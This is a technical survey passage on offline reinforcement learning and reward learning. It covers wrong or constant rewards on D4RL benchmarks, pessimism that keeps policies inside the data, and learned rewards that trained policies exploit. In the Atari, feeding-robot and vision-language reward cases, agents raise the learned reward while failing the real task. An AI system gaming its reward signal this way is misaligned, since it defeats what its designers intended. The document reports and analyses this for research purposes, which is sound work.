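PU learning and related methods try to make the learned reward more accurate, but in offline training that accuracy sometimes hardly matters. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) took datasets from D4RL, a widely used benchmark for offline algorithms, and replaced every reward with zero or with the dataset's average reward. On many of the datasets, the resulting policies did about as well as policies trained on the true reward. Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021) had reported the same scores in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*.

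### Which datasets need a reward

The table gives average returns over three training runs of advantage-weighted regression (AWR), a common offline algorithm. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy and "random" data from an untrained one.

| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah-medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Hopper-medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
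| Hopper-random | 123 | 130 | 29 | 18 |
| Flow-merge-random | 160 | 85 | 86 | 117 |
| Maze2d-umaze | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 |
| Maze2d-medium | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |

The clearest exceptions are the two mazes and flow-merge, a traffic-control task. In the mazes, a ball has to roll to a fixed target, but the recordings show it travelling between randomly chosen places, so without a reward, nothing in the data distinguishes the target from anywhere else. On the medium maze and flow-merge, policies trained on zero or average rewards did worse than a random policy.

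Shin and colleagues also list halfcheetah-random and one kitchen task as exceptions, but these are weaker cases. Halfcheetah-random lies exactly on their threshold, and the printed score for the kitchen task is 0.3 with both the true reward and zero reward. They also write that trivial rewards often lead to expert performance on expert data. Their AWR scores don't support this for halfcheetah. The expert data gave similar returns with the true reward (468) and zero reward (493) because both policies were poor, far below the 4,096 from medium data.

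The success of zero rewards has a simple explanation for AWR. This algorithm chooses the policy that maximises

$$\sum_{(s,a)} \log \pi(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(s,a)-V(s)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where the sum runs over the recorded data, $R(s,a)$ is the return that followed the action in the recording, $V(s)$ is the average return from that state, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the algorithm favours the better actions. If every reward is zero, $R$ and $V$ are zero too, so every recorded action has a weight of 1. The formula is then the objective of behaviour cloning.

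All constant rewards give the same result when episodes have the same length. When some episodes end early, a positive constant gives longer episodes a higher return, so AWR copies them more. Hopper's episodes end when the robot falls, so a positive constant favours staying upright. This probably explains why the score on hopper-random was 130 with the average reward but only 29 with zero reward.

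Cloning can explain a policy that performs about as well as the recordings, but not one that performs much better. Li and colleagues found such policies when they trained an algorithm called ATAC on the hopper-medium dataset. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, the recorded behaviour scored 44 and a cloned policy scored 53. ATAC scored 85 with the true reward, 94 with every reward set to zero, and 92 with the sign of every reward reversed.

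### Staying inside the data

According to Li and colleagues, offline training can succeed with a wrong reward when the algorithm avoids leaving the data, which they call a survival instinct. Every policy that stays within the data must also happen to perform well under the true reward.

Let $c(s,a)$ be 1 if an action never occurs in the data at that state, and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves this problem, even though nobody programmed the constraint into it:

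$$\max_\pi\; G_{\hat r}(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad G_c(\pi) = 0$$

The policy collects as much learned reward $\hat r$ as it can without ever leaving the data.

The constraint comes from the way pessimism handles missing information. The data say nothing about rewards outside them, so a pessimistic algorithm guards against very low ones. Its guarantee therefore covers every reward that agrees with $\hat r$ on the data, including $\hat r - \lambda c$, which charges a large fine $\lambda$ for each step outside. Let $\pi^\dagger$ be the best policy under $\hat r$ that never leaves the data. The guarantee for the trained policy $\hat\pi$ then says

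$$G_{\hat r}(\pi^\dagger) - G_{\hat r}(\hat\pi) + \lambda\, G_c(\hat\pi) \;\le\; e$$

where $e$ is an error that shrinks as the dataset grows. The fine is never negative, so $\hat\pi$ collects nearly as much learned reward as $\pi^\dagger$. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the difference between the two returns can't be below $-2/(1-\gamma)$. It follows that

$$G_c(\hat\pi) \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big(\frac{2}{1-\gamma} + e\Big)$$

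With $\gamma = 0.99$, a fine of 10,000 and a small $e$, the policy spends at most about 0.02 discounted steps outside the data.

This constraint applies to the whole future, whereas cloning only makes each action resemble a recorded one. If the recordings stop where a robot was about to fall, a cloned policy may copy the actions that led to that point. A pessimistic policy avoids those actions because no recording continues past it.

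Staying inside the data helps only if the data are suitable. Li and colleagues call a dataset $1/\varepsilon$-positively biased for a class of rewards if, for every reward in the class, any policy within $\delta$ of solving the constrained problem has true regret of at most $\varepsilon + O(\delta)$. If $\varepsilon$ is small, every such policy is nearly optimal, even if the reward used in training was wrong.

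Their main theorem assumes that the data cover the best true policy and are $1/\varepsilon$-positively biased. With high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm then has a true regret of at most $\varepsilon$ plus a term that vanishes as pessimism and the amount of data increase. It also rarely leaves the data. Li and colleagues call offline training doubly robust because either a correct reward or a positive bias is enough.

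Data are positively biased, by definition, when everything a pessimistic algorithm might learn from them is good, so the definition already assumes much of the success it is meant to explain. Predicting whether a wrong reward will do harm requires conditions that can be checked without training a policy on it.

### When are data positively biased?

Data from a deterministic optimal expert are positively biased for every reward. Such an expert always takes the same action in a given state, so a policy can stay within the data only by copying the expert. If the expert is deterministic but not optimal, the trained policy does about as well as the expert.

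This fails if the expert acts randomly and sometimes takes a very bad action. Suppose a robot arm earns a true reward of 1 per step while it holds up a stack of cubes. At each step the expert has a one in a thousand chance of letting go, and the recording then shows the cubes staying on the floor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the expert's return is about 91, and a perfect clone would earn the same. But if the rewards are negated, the best policy that takes only actions found in the data lets go immediately and has a true return of 0. The constraint in the theorem only distinguishes actions that occur in the data from those that don't, but practical algorithms often penalise rare actions too, which may prevent this failure.

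A dataset can also be positively biased even when the policies that collected it were poor, if someone stopped the recordings whenever things went wrong. A policy that stays inside the data must then avoid whatever made people stop recording. Li and colleagues call this length bias, because longer recordings are better. In one version of the condition, no recorded action reduces the best achievable future return by more than $\varepsilon'$. Any policy that stays inside the data then has regret of at most $\varepsilon'/(1-\gamma)$.

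If neither condition holds, the learned reward has to be accurate, but only on the recorded data. Li and colleagues show that if it is within $\varepsilon_1$ of the true reward on all recorded states and actions, apart from potential shaping, the regret is at most about $2\varepsilon_1/(1-\gamma)$. This is the earlier worst-case bound, except that errors outside the data do not affect it.

### A grid with lava

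Li and colleagues illustrate the length bias with a small grid in which an agent has 20 steps to reach a key. The agent earns 1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for any other move, and it can stay at the key without further penalty. In 100 of the dataset's 500 runs, the agent takes the best route to the key and stays there until step 20. In the other 400, it touches the lava and the recording stops immediately.

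A cloned policy copied the most common route, touched the lava and got a return of −1.19. A pessimistic algorithm called PEVI got 0.92, the best possible return, whether it was given the true reward or zero, random or negated rewards.

PEVI works backwards from the last step. It gives a very low value to any state with no recorded action at that step, and it subtracts $\beta/\sqrt{n}$ from the value of an action recorded $n$ times. Suppose $\beta = 1$, every reward is zero, and ten steps remain. The route to the key has 100 recordings, so PEVI subtracts 0.1 at each step, which gives the rest of the route a value of −1. A state in which the recordings have stopped has a value of −11. Negating the rewards makes touching the lava worth +1, which is too little to offset the low value of what follows. The only route with recordings for all 20 steps leads to the key, so PEVI chooses that route.

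### Sixteen thousand agents

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents to see how often this happens on standard benchmarks. They used five algorithms: ATAC and PSPI, which are provably pessimistic; implicit Q-learning (IQL) and conservative Q-learning (CQL), which are popular in practice; and the decision transformer, which predicts actions from recent history and a target return. The three wrong rewards were zero everywhere, a random number between 0 and 1 for each recorded step, and the true reward with its sign reversed.

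They tested 15 D4RL datasets, five each for the one-legged hopper, the two-legged walker2d and the two-legged runner halfcheetah. These are ATAC's scores on nine of them, averaged over ten training runs:

| Dataset | Data | Cloning | True | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper-medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
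| Hopper-medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d-medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker2d-medium-replay | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| Walker2d-expert | 107.1 | 108.3 | 110.2 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 |
| Halfcheetah-medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Halfcheetah-medium-replay | 27.2 | 35.9 | 47.4 | 33.7 | 31.1 | 40.3 |
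| Halfcheetah-medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On hopper and walker2d, where episodes end when the robot falls, policies trained with even the worst of the three wrong rewards beat cloning by more than a point on seven of the ten datasets. The policies were also good at staying upright. On hopper-medium, the recorded episodes lasted an average of 457 steps out of a possible 1,000, while ATAC's policies lasted 808 steps with the true reward and at least 997 with each of the wrong ones.

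But these agents also got information about the task from how their data was prepared. Benchmark files normally mark a fall as a final state that lasts forever, so an agent could stay inside the data by falling. Li and colleagues therefore deleted the falls before training on wrong rewards. On hopper-random, deleting the falls also raised ATAC's score with the true reward from 5.6 to 18.8, so most of the apparent advantage of zero rewards came from the deletion.

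They also tuned how pessimistic most of the algorithms were, trying up to four settings for each dataset and reward and keeping the one with the best true score. Someone without the true reward couldn't have done this, so the scores show what is possible with a wrong reward and a well-chosen setting.

The other 15 datasets came from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door or inserting a peg. Each dataset had 10 runs of a scripted policy and 100 runs of the same policy with noise added to its actions. Averaged over the 15 tasks, cloning succeeded 71% of the time, while ATAC succeeded 73% with the true reward, 72% with zero rewards and 71% with negated ones. The reward made almost no difference on average, but offline training had almost no advantage over cloning. Results on individual tasks varied widely. On peg insertion, cloning succeeded 58% of the time and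 ATAC with negated rewards 92%. On opening a drawer, cloning succeeded 88% of the time and ATAC with zero rewards 35%.

Here, too, the data contained information about what counted as success. Li and colleagues ended each successful run with a marker that made the success state last forever, whereas failed runs stopped after 500 steps. They write that without these markers the data would generally not be positively biased, since every run would have the same length.

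A separate test trained ATAC with the ordinary reward on 16 datasets after every unsafe step had been deleted. Its policies stayed within the safety limit on 9 of the 16 tasks. The best specialised method for each task, which also learned from the unsafe steps, stayed within it on 7. On the four tasks that involved moving in circles, ATAC exceeded the limit by a factor of about 3 to 6.

### Where wrong rewards fail

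Halfcheetah's episodes always last 1,000 steps, so its data have no length bias. On most of its datasets, policies trained with wrong rewards scored at most about as well as cloning. The medium-expert dataset is the most informative because it mixes runs from two policies, one that scores about 41 and an expert that scores about 88. A policy can stay inside the data by copying either, so the reward determines which one it copies. With negated rewards, ATAC (41.0), PSPI (42.2), CQL (42.4) and IQL (37.9) all scored about as well as the worse policy.

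The medium-replay datasets contain behaviour from many stages of a policy's training, so a policy can stay inside the data in many ways. With wrong rewards, ATAC still scored well above cloning on hopper and walker2d, but far below its scores with the true reward. On hopper-medium-replay, PSPI lost even more than ATAC, scoring 101 with the true reward but only 32 with zero rewards and 31 with negated ones. With varied data, offline training can therefore learn a better policy from the right reward, but a wrong reward also does more harm.

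Li and colleagues report that CQL scored 81.4 on walker2d-medium with the true reward, but 2.0, 1.2 and 14.5 with zero, random and negated rewards. The wrong rewards may not be the cause, because CQL also scored only 2.1 with the true reward when the falls were missing from the data. They suspect that training becomes unstable without final states. On the walker2d expert data, CQL scored about 108 with every reward.

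The decision transformer's scores barely changed with the reward. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, it scored between 78 and 81 across the four rewards. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the decision transformer does not explicitly maximise the return.

If a method can succeed with a wrong reward, correcting the reward may not be enough to correct the policy. Li and colleagues warn that when biases in a dataset conflict with what the user wants, even the true reward may not produce the intended behaviour. For example, changing the reward labels can't easily remove a gender or racial bias if the policy learns mostly from which behaviour was recorded.

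### One learned reward, two algorithms

The wrong rewards above were artificial. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues, 2020) studied rewards learned from real but limited supervision. Using camera images, a simulated robot arm had to put an object in a box, insert one object into another, slide an object, or stack a banana. Each task had about 8,000 stored episodes, half of them available for learning the reward. The true reward was 1 once the task was solved and 0 before.

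The study compared several ways of learning the reward. ORIL trains a classifier to separate demonstrations from unlabelled episodes. The study's own method, time-guided reward, labels the first part of every demonstration as failure, the rest as success, and all unlabelled episodes as failure. It then splits the data in half, trains a classifier on each half, and uses each classifier to relabel the other half. A third method uses a few demonstrations with success labels for every step and treats unlabelled episodes as failures.

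The policies were trained with critic-regularised regression (CRR), the offline algorithm also used in ORIL. With 181 to 371 demonstrations per task, the time-guided reward was consistently among the best methods, and in several cases its results came close to those with the true reward. The approach with step-by-step labels did about as well with only 16 to 47 demonstrations. Cloning the demonstrations earned between a third and two thirds of the score that CRR reached with the true reward.

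Konyushkova and colleagues then asked whether they could predict which reward model would produce a good policy. Successful steps are rare, so accuracy and recall, the share of real successes that the model finds, were of little use. They had another 59 to 101 episodes labelled per task and measured precision, F-score and AUC-PR. Precision is the share of steps marked as successes that really are successes. The F-score combines precision with recall. AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises the trade-off between precision and recall over all thresholds.

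In the two plotted tasks, box and insertion, all three measures correlated with the trained policy's return, but not strongly enough to identify the best reward model. Reward models with very high scores reliably led to good policies, but so did some with low scores, including several versions of ORIL on the insertion task. Konyushkova and colleagues conclude that offline training tolerates noisy rewards.

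The relationship is loose partly because these measures ignore where the errors occur. In these datasets, a successful episode ends 20 steps after the task is solved. Suppose one reward model rewards those 20 steps and also the 20 before them. Another rewards the correct 20 steps, but also 20 steps in each of an equal number of failed episodes. Both have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F-score of 0.67. But the first model rewards only successful episodes, while the second gives some failed episodes as much reward as successful ones.

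The choice of training algorithm made a much larger difference. Konyushkova and colleagues trained CRR and another algorithm, D4PG, on the same learned reward. CRR stayed close to its score with the true reward on all four tasks, while D4PG failed completely.

One explanation is that CRR and D4PG use the reward differently. Both train a critic, a network that predicts future return. CRR then clones the recorded actions, giving more weight to those the critic rates highly. If the reward is wrong, CRR may copy the wrong actions, but only ones that were recorded. D4PG changes its actions in whatever direction raises the critic's prediction, so it can move towards unrecorded actions whose value the critic overestimates.

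This fits the account of Li and colleagues, but Konyushkova and colleagues call it an intuitive explanation that needs further investigation. Even with the true reward, D4PG did worse than CRR and reached reasonable scores on only two tasks. The comparison also used only one of the learned rewards, so it doesn't show how the gap between the algorithms depends on the size or kind of error.

### Testing with a wrong reward

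The constant-reward version of GAIL showed that a policy can score well without an informative reward. Li and colleagues therefore recommend testing offline algorithms with deliberately wrong rewards too. If a wrong reward gives an equally good policy on the same data, the experiment provides no evidence that the learned reward is good.

Shin and colleagues' scores show how much this control can change the interpretation. They also trained AWR on rewards learned from comparisons between pairs of recorded clips, using the true reward to decide which clip was better. The scores below are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and AWR with the true reward gets 100.

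| Dataset | Zero reward | Average reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2d-umaze | 10 | 13 | 94 |
| Maze2d-medium | −11 | −16 | 86 |
| Hopper-medium | 83 | 104 | 94 |
| Halfcheetah-medium | 95 | 97 | 103 |

When compared with the controls, only the maze results are good evidence that the learned reward captured the task. On hopper-medium, the learned reward did worse than giving every step the same reward. Without the controls, it would look about equally successful on all four datasets.

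Konyushkova and colleagues report no results with zero or random rewards, but they did train CRR on flat labels, which partly serves the same purpose. This did worse than cloning on sliding, as in the ORIL experiments, and also on insertion. A poor reward clearly hurts performance on those two tasks, so a good score there is evidence of a better reward. Flat labels worked well on the box task, so a good score there is weaker evidence.

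The control can also make the reward seem more important than it is. CQL collapses on walker2d with the wrong reward, but it also fails with the true reward when the data contain no falls, so the collapse alone doesn't show that the reward matters. A fair test therefore needs runs with the true reward and the wrong reward on identical data, with the same tuning.

Some researchers have responded by building datasets on which training with a wrong reward should fail. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) introduces datasets from Meta-World and another simulator, because methods can score well on D4RL without learning anything about the task. On many of the new tasks, existing methods for learning rewards from comparisons failed even with a large number of comparisons.

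A stricter test is to train for opposite goals on the same data, since no dataset can be biased towards both. Shin and colleagues did this with 1,000 random recordings of a cart with a pole attached. They learned one reward for spinning the pole clockwise and another for spinning it anticlockwise. In the recordings, the pole spun in each direction for about 72 of every 200 steps. The policy trained to spin it clockwise did so for 128 steps, and the anticlockwise policy did so for 190.

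## What happens when a new policy is trained against a finished reward?

A policy that practises in the environment lacks the protection that pessimism gives in offline training. Engineers often want to infer a reward once, save it, and later use it to train a new policy in the environment, perhaps for a different robot or room. The policy that learned alongside the reward has often imitated the expert well, but that is weak evidence that the saved reward will work for a new policy.

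### What a successful imitator leaves behind

GAIL is the clearest case. Once the learner matches the expert, the classifier's best output is one half on everything they both do, so the reward there is constant. The classifier's objective gives no weight to behaviour that neither of them shows, so its output there depends on how the network extrapolates. If that output is also one half, all policies earn the same return in a task of fixed length, and a new policy for a robot arm would earn as much for dropping cubes as for stacking them.

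The earlier rewards did contain information, but only about how the expert differed from the learner at the time. Suppose the arm's early attempts knock the cubes over, and the classifier learns to give such states a low reward. Once the arm stops knocking cubes over, the new data contain no fallen cubes, and later updates can erase what the classifier learned about them. A new policy also knocks cubes over at first, but the finished classifier was last trained on fallen cubes long ago and may no longer give them a low reward.

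Many versions of GAIL add a bonus for randomness, weighted by $\lambda$, as does the objective in *Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2022). The final reward then can't be exactly constant, because under a constant reward the bonus would make the policy act at random. But the reward's preferences between actions shrink with $\lambda$. If the final policy takes one action nine times as often as another, their learned values differ by $\lambda \ln 9$, or about 0.002 when $\lambda = 0.001$. Noise in a trained network can easily hide a difference that small.

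*EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) argues that retraining can be expected to work with older IRL algorithms, because these algorithms fully train a policy on every reward they try. This is right for maximum causal entropy IRL, where the bonus for randomness gives each reward a single best policy. Without the bonus, several policies can tie for best. In the apprenticeship example, hanging back and rushing had the same value at the final weights, so a new policy trained on those weights could rush every time.

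Sapora and colleagues tested retraining on simulated walking and hopping robots. They ran a GAIL-style method on 100 expert runs, kept the final reward, and trained a new policy on it from scratch in the same environment. On Ant, the new policy's true return was negative. On Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, the new policy stopped improving well below the expert's level.

Their main remedy is to train the classifier on all of the learner's attempts instead of just the latest ones. Suppose half of the stored attempts look just like the expert's and the other half are failures in states the expert never visits. The best classifier then gives a finished stack a one-third probability of coming from the learner, so the reward is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, for a finished stack and 0 for a failure. The reward still describes the task even though the current policy has mastered it. They also average five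 classifiers, each paired with its own policy, and occasionally restart the policies from scratch so that the training data keeps including unskilled attempts.

With these changes, retraining worked much better, though it was slow on Walker and Ant. Sapora and colleagues sped it up with a shaping term, which they found by an evolutionary search over 300 generations of 64 candidates. Each candidate required part of a training run, so the search makes sense only where simulation takes little compute. With the shaping term, new policies matched or exceeded the expert on Hopper and Humanoid. Shaping only helps training find the behaviour that the reward already ranks highest, so it can't correct a reward that overrates bad behaviour.

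### How practice finds overrated behaviour

A reward that still describes the task can also fail, because training favours behaviour that the reward overrates. Suppose one behaviour has a true return of 60 and every alternative has 50, while the learned returns have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5. With 10 alternatives, the best behaviour also has the highest learned return about two times in three. With 1,000 alternatives, it does so only about one time in eight, because the highest learned return among the alternatives is about 66. The reward is equally accurate in both cases, but the wider search finds larger errors, so a better training algorithm can produce a worse policy.

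*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some exploitable error is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large. The reason is that returns are linear in a policy's occupancy measure, so unless the true and learned returns always rise and fall together, some small change in behaviour raises the learned return and lowers the true one. This guarantees only that the learned reward ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. Experiments are needed to find out how much harm training does by changing behaviour in such a way.

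In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested this directly by training agents on nine Atari games without using the score as a reward. Each agent began by imitating human players, and a reward model learned from comparisons between pairs of clips, each less than two seconds long. In most runs, a program made the comparisons according to the true score, supplying 6,800 of them over 50 million steps of play. The labelled clips therefore covered less than 1% of the agent's experience, but new labels kept arriving as the agent's behaviour changed.

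Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original set-up in any game, even though having a fully trained reward from the start should have made learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the learned reward kept rising while the true score collapsed.

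The reward models had looked fairly good beforehand. Over 1,000 steps, the learned reward generally tracked the true score, although this check used the behaviour of agents that had trained alongside the models. Over 25 steps it tracked the score less closely, and Ibarz and colleagues write that agents can exploit rewards that arrive slightly early or late.

During joint training, such loopholes didn't last. When an agent began to exploit one, the annotator saw clips of the new behaviour and gave labels that corrected the reward. Adversarial imitation also corrects overrated behaviour as it appears, but GAIL's classifier predicts whether the expert or the agent produced a state, while the annotator judges how good the outcome is. The Atari reward therefore stayed informative after the agent succeeded. The frozen version failed for a different reason than GAIL's final reward did. It had been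 trained without labels for the new agent's particular mistakes, though this didn't cause a comparable collapse in the other six games.

### High accuracy, wrong behaviour

Collecting more labels of the same kind may not prevent this. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated tasks: moving an arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch. The comparisons were between recordings of an expert policy with different amounts of noise added. The models' inputs included everything needed to work out the true reward. The results are averages over three training runs.

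| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The failures came from errors in the learned reward, not from poor training. In all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward had a higher return under that reward than the successful policy did. In the scratching task, for example, its return was 16.6, compared with 10.3 for the successful policy.

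The feeding task shows how a model can be this accurate and still fail. Let $d$ be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, negative when the spoon is behind it. A sensible reward is $-|d|$, which is highest at the mouth. In most recordings the spoon approaches from the front, where $-|d|$ and $-d$ are equal, so the comparisons barely distinguish them. The model learned something close to $-d$. When the spoon is 30 centimetres behind the mouth, the sensible reward is −30 but the learned one is about +30, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

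In the reaching task, the reward model also received the arm's joint angles and speeds, which have no effect on the true reward but were correlated with it in the data. The trained arm folded up and spun very fast. As Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant inputs, the policy's true performance improved almost linearly. The irrelevant inputs also made the policy stray much further from the behaviour the reward model was trained on. Across their experiments, a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons was only weakly related to the policy's performance, so it would have been a poor way to choose between reward models.

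### Newer reward models for robots

Many robotics researchers now use vision-language models to judge whether a robot has succeeded. Such a model is trained on far more data than the reward models above, but a policy can still exploit it. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model received a written instruction and the images so far, and returned a reward of 1 or 0. A policy trained only on this reward earned more and more reward but never completed the task. On the Assemble-Nut task, the model gave rewards before the robot had assembled anything. To fix this, the paper uses demonstrations to improve the model's prompt.

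Instruction wording is another source of error. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) documents cases where paraphrasing the instruction gives the same recording contradictory rewards. Each wording in effect defines a different fixed reward, which may have its own loopholes.

Researchers have begun to test for exploitation directly. *CriticHack* (2026) evaluates visual rewards while robot policies optimise them. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which introduces a video-based reward model for robots, tests resistance to exploitation separately from accuracy.

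Finished rewards can also work well. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write reward functions as programs, and an evolutionary search to improve them until they explained the expert's behaviour. It tested these rewards on simulated locomotion, instructions in a grid world and tasks on an Android phone. The resulting policies were strong compared with those from imitation methods and from reinforcement learning with the true reward. Programs may be less likely than neural networks to depend accidentally on irrelevant features, and a person can read them before training a policy on them.

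### A reward from a fine-tuned language model

Language models also learn from demonstrations, usually by a form of behaviour cloning called supervised fine-tuning. The demonstrations are written answers, and training makes each token (a word or part of one) more probable given the text before it. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, extract a reward from the fine-tuned model and use it to train the model further. The state $s_t$ is the text so far, the action $a_t$ is the next token, and there is no discounting. If the model acts like a maximum causal entropy expert, then

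$$\log \pi(a_t\mid s_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r$ is a reward that explains the answers and $V$ is the expected future return. The model's log-probabilities are therefore a shaped version of $r$.

Log-probabilities are never positive, so a model rewarded with them can increase its total reward by ending its answers early. To offset this, Li, Vu and colleagues subtract the log-probability under a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning. The reward for a token is then positive if the second half of fine-tuning made that token more likely.

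The experiments used four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and 100,000 demonstrations. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the new answers to those of the fine-tuned model in 55% to 67% of comparisons, depending on the model and the set of prompts. Scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked from 1 to 10, rose by 0.2 to 0.5. Without the checkpoint, the win rate was below 50% in 11 of 12 cases.

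So a reward inferred from demonstrations can improve on the cloned policy. But this test was less demanding than the Atari test, because training began from the fine-tuned model instead of from scratch. The reported scores also come from the end of training, so they don't show whether quality would fall if training continued.

Li, Vu and colleagues also prove a theorem that seems to guarantee an accurate reward when the policy is accurate. They treat IRL as a game over the objective

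$$\langle \rho_E - \rho_\pi,\, r\rangle - H(\pi) - \psi(r)$$

which the reward player maximises and the policy player minimises. The first term is the expert's advantage over the policy under $r$, $H$ is the bonus for randomness, and $\psi$ is a penalty on rewards. Let $\hat r(\pi)$ be the reward player's best reply to a policy, and let $r^*$ be the reward at the saddle point, where neither player can do better by changing alone. If the penalty curves upwards with a curvature of at least $\mu$ in every direction, the theorem gives

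$$\|\hat r(\pi) - r^*\| \le \frac{1}{\mu}\,\|\rho_\pi - \rho_E\|_*$$

where the two sides use a matching pair of norms. At the best reply, the slope of the penalty must equal the difference in occupancy, so $\nabla\psi(\hat r(\pi)) = \rho_E - \rho_\pi$. The proof assumes that the policy matches the expert at the saddle point, which makes $\nabla\psi(r^*)$ zero. The curvature then limits how far apart two rewards with these slopes can be.

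However, $r^*$ isn't the true reward. A slope of zero means that $r^*$ is the reward with the smallest penalty. The designer determines this reward by choosing $\psi$, regardless of what the expert does. With the common penalty $\psi(r) = \tfrac{\mu}{2}\|r\|^2$, $r^*$ is zero everywhere and $\hat r(\pi) = (\rho_E-\rho_\pi)/\mu$. The learned reward therefore approaches zero as the policy approaches the expert, much as it does in GAIL.

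The proof's assumptions also rarely all hold at once. If $r^*$ is zero, the policy player's objective rewards only randomness, so it chooses tokens at random and matches the expert only if the expert does the same. Replacing $\rho_E$ in the bound with the occupancy measure of the saddle-point policy repairs the proof, but the bound still gives no information about the true reward.

The theorem doesn't cover the reward in the experiments either, because that reward is a difference between two models' log-probabilities rather than the best reply $\hat r(\pi)$. The checkpoint's log-probabilities are a shaped version of a different reward, one that would explain the checkpoint's behaviour, so the difference is not a shaped version of $r$ alone and may rank answers differently.

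Another result in the paper concerns the true reward. If further training raises the learned return by $m$, the true return rises by at least $m - 2H\|r-\hat r\|_\infty$, where $H$ now stands for the maximum length of an answer and $\|r-\hat r\|_\infty$ is the largest error on any token. For 500 tokens and a largest error of 0.01, the learned return must rise by more than 10 before the bound guarantees any improvement in the true return. Nobody knows this largest error in practice, and it can't be derived from the saddle-point theorem.

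### When the environment changes

A learned reward can also fail in a new environment because it can have the old dynamics built into it. Suppose a robot at a conveyor belt can press one of two buttons. The left button carries a cube into a tray, which earns a true reward of 1 on arrival, and the right button drops it on the floor, which earns 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the robot's demonstrations fit the true reward and a penalty of 0.99 for pressing the right button equally well. The penalty is the true reward plus potential shaping, calculated from what each button originally does. If someone reverses the belt, a policy trained on the true reward will press the right button, but a policy trained on the penalty will still press the left one and drop the cube on the floor.

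This problem arises only when the environment changes. Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* that any reward that explains a maximum causal entropy expert gives the correct differences in return between policies, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. Even the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, which behaviour cloning can estimate, is such a reward. But the proof assumes exact probabilities for every action, so it does not cover the errors in the Atari and feeding experiments.

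Adversarial IRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2018, tries to separate the reward from the old dynamics. Its classifier estimates the probability that a step from $s$ to $s'$ came from the expert as

$$D = \frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s') + \pi(a\mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

where $g$ and $h$ are neural networks and $\pi$ is the learner's policy. When the learner matches the expert, $D$ is one half, as in GAIL. But because the formula contains the policy's own probability, $D$ can be one half only if $f = \log\pi(a\mid s)$. The function $f$ therefore keeps its information after the imitation succeeds.

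Used alone, $f$ would be as misleading as the penalty on the right button, because the expert's log-probabilities depend on the old dynamics. The method therefore splits $f$ into two parts, $g$ and $h$. The network $h$ should absorb the shaping and leave the reward in $g$, and a new policy trains only on $g$.

We can check when this works. Suppose the true reward $r$ depends only on the state and every action has a certain outcome. The expert's log-probability is then $r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$. Setting this equal to $f$ and writing $w = h - V$ gives

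$$g(s) - r(s) - w(s) = -\gamma\, w(s')$$

The left side depends only on the current state, so $w$ must be the same in every state that can follow the current one. If enough states are linked in this way, $w$ is constant everywhere, and $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant.

These conditions are strong. If the true reward includes a penalty for motor effort, $g(s)$ can't represent it. If outcomes are random, the expert's log-probability depends on the average of $V$ over the possible outcomes, but $f$ uses the value of $V$ at the outcome that occurred. Even with a correct $g$, someone must still train a policy on it in the new environment, as Viano and colleagues note. For cases where that isn't possible, they train the policy in a simulator with an opponent that sometimes takes over the controls. When the amount of interference was well chosen, these policies transferred better than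 those from ordinary imitation in their tests with altered friction and mass.

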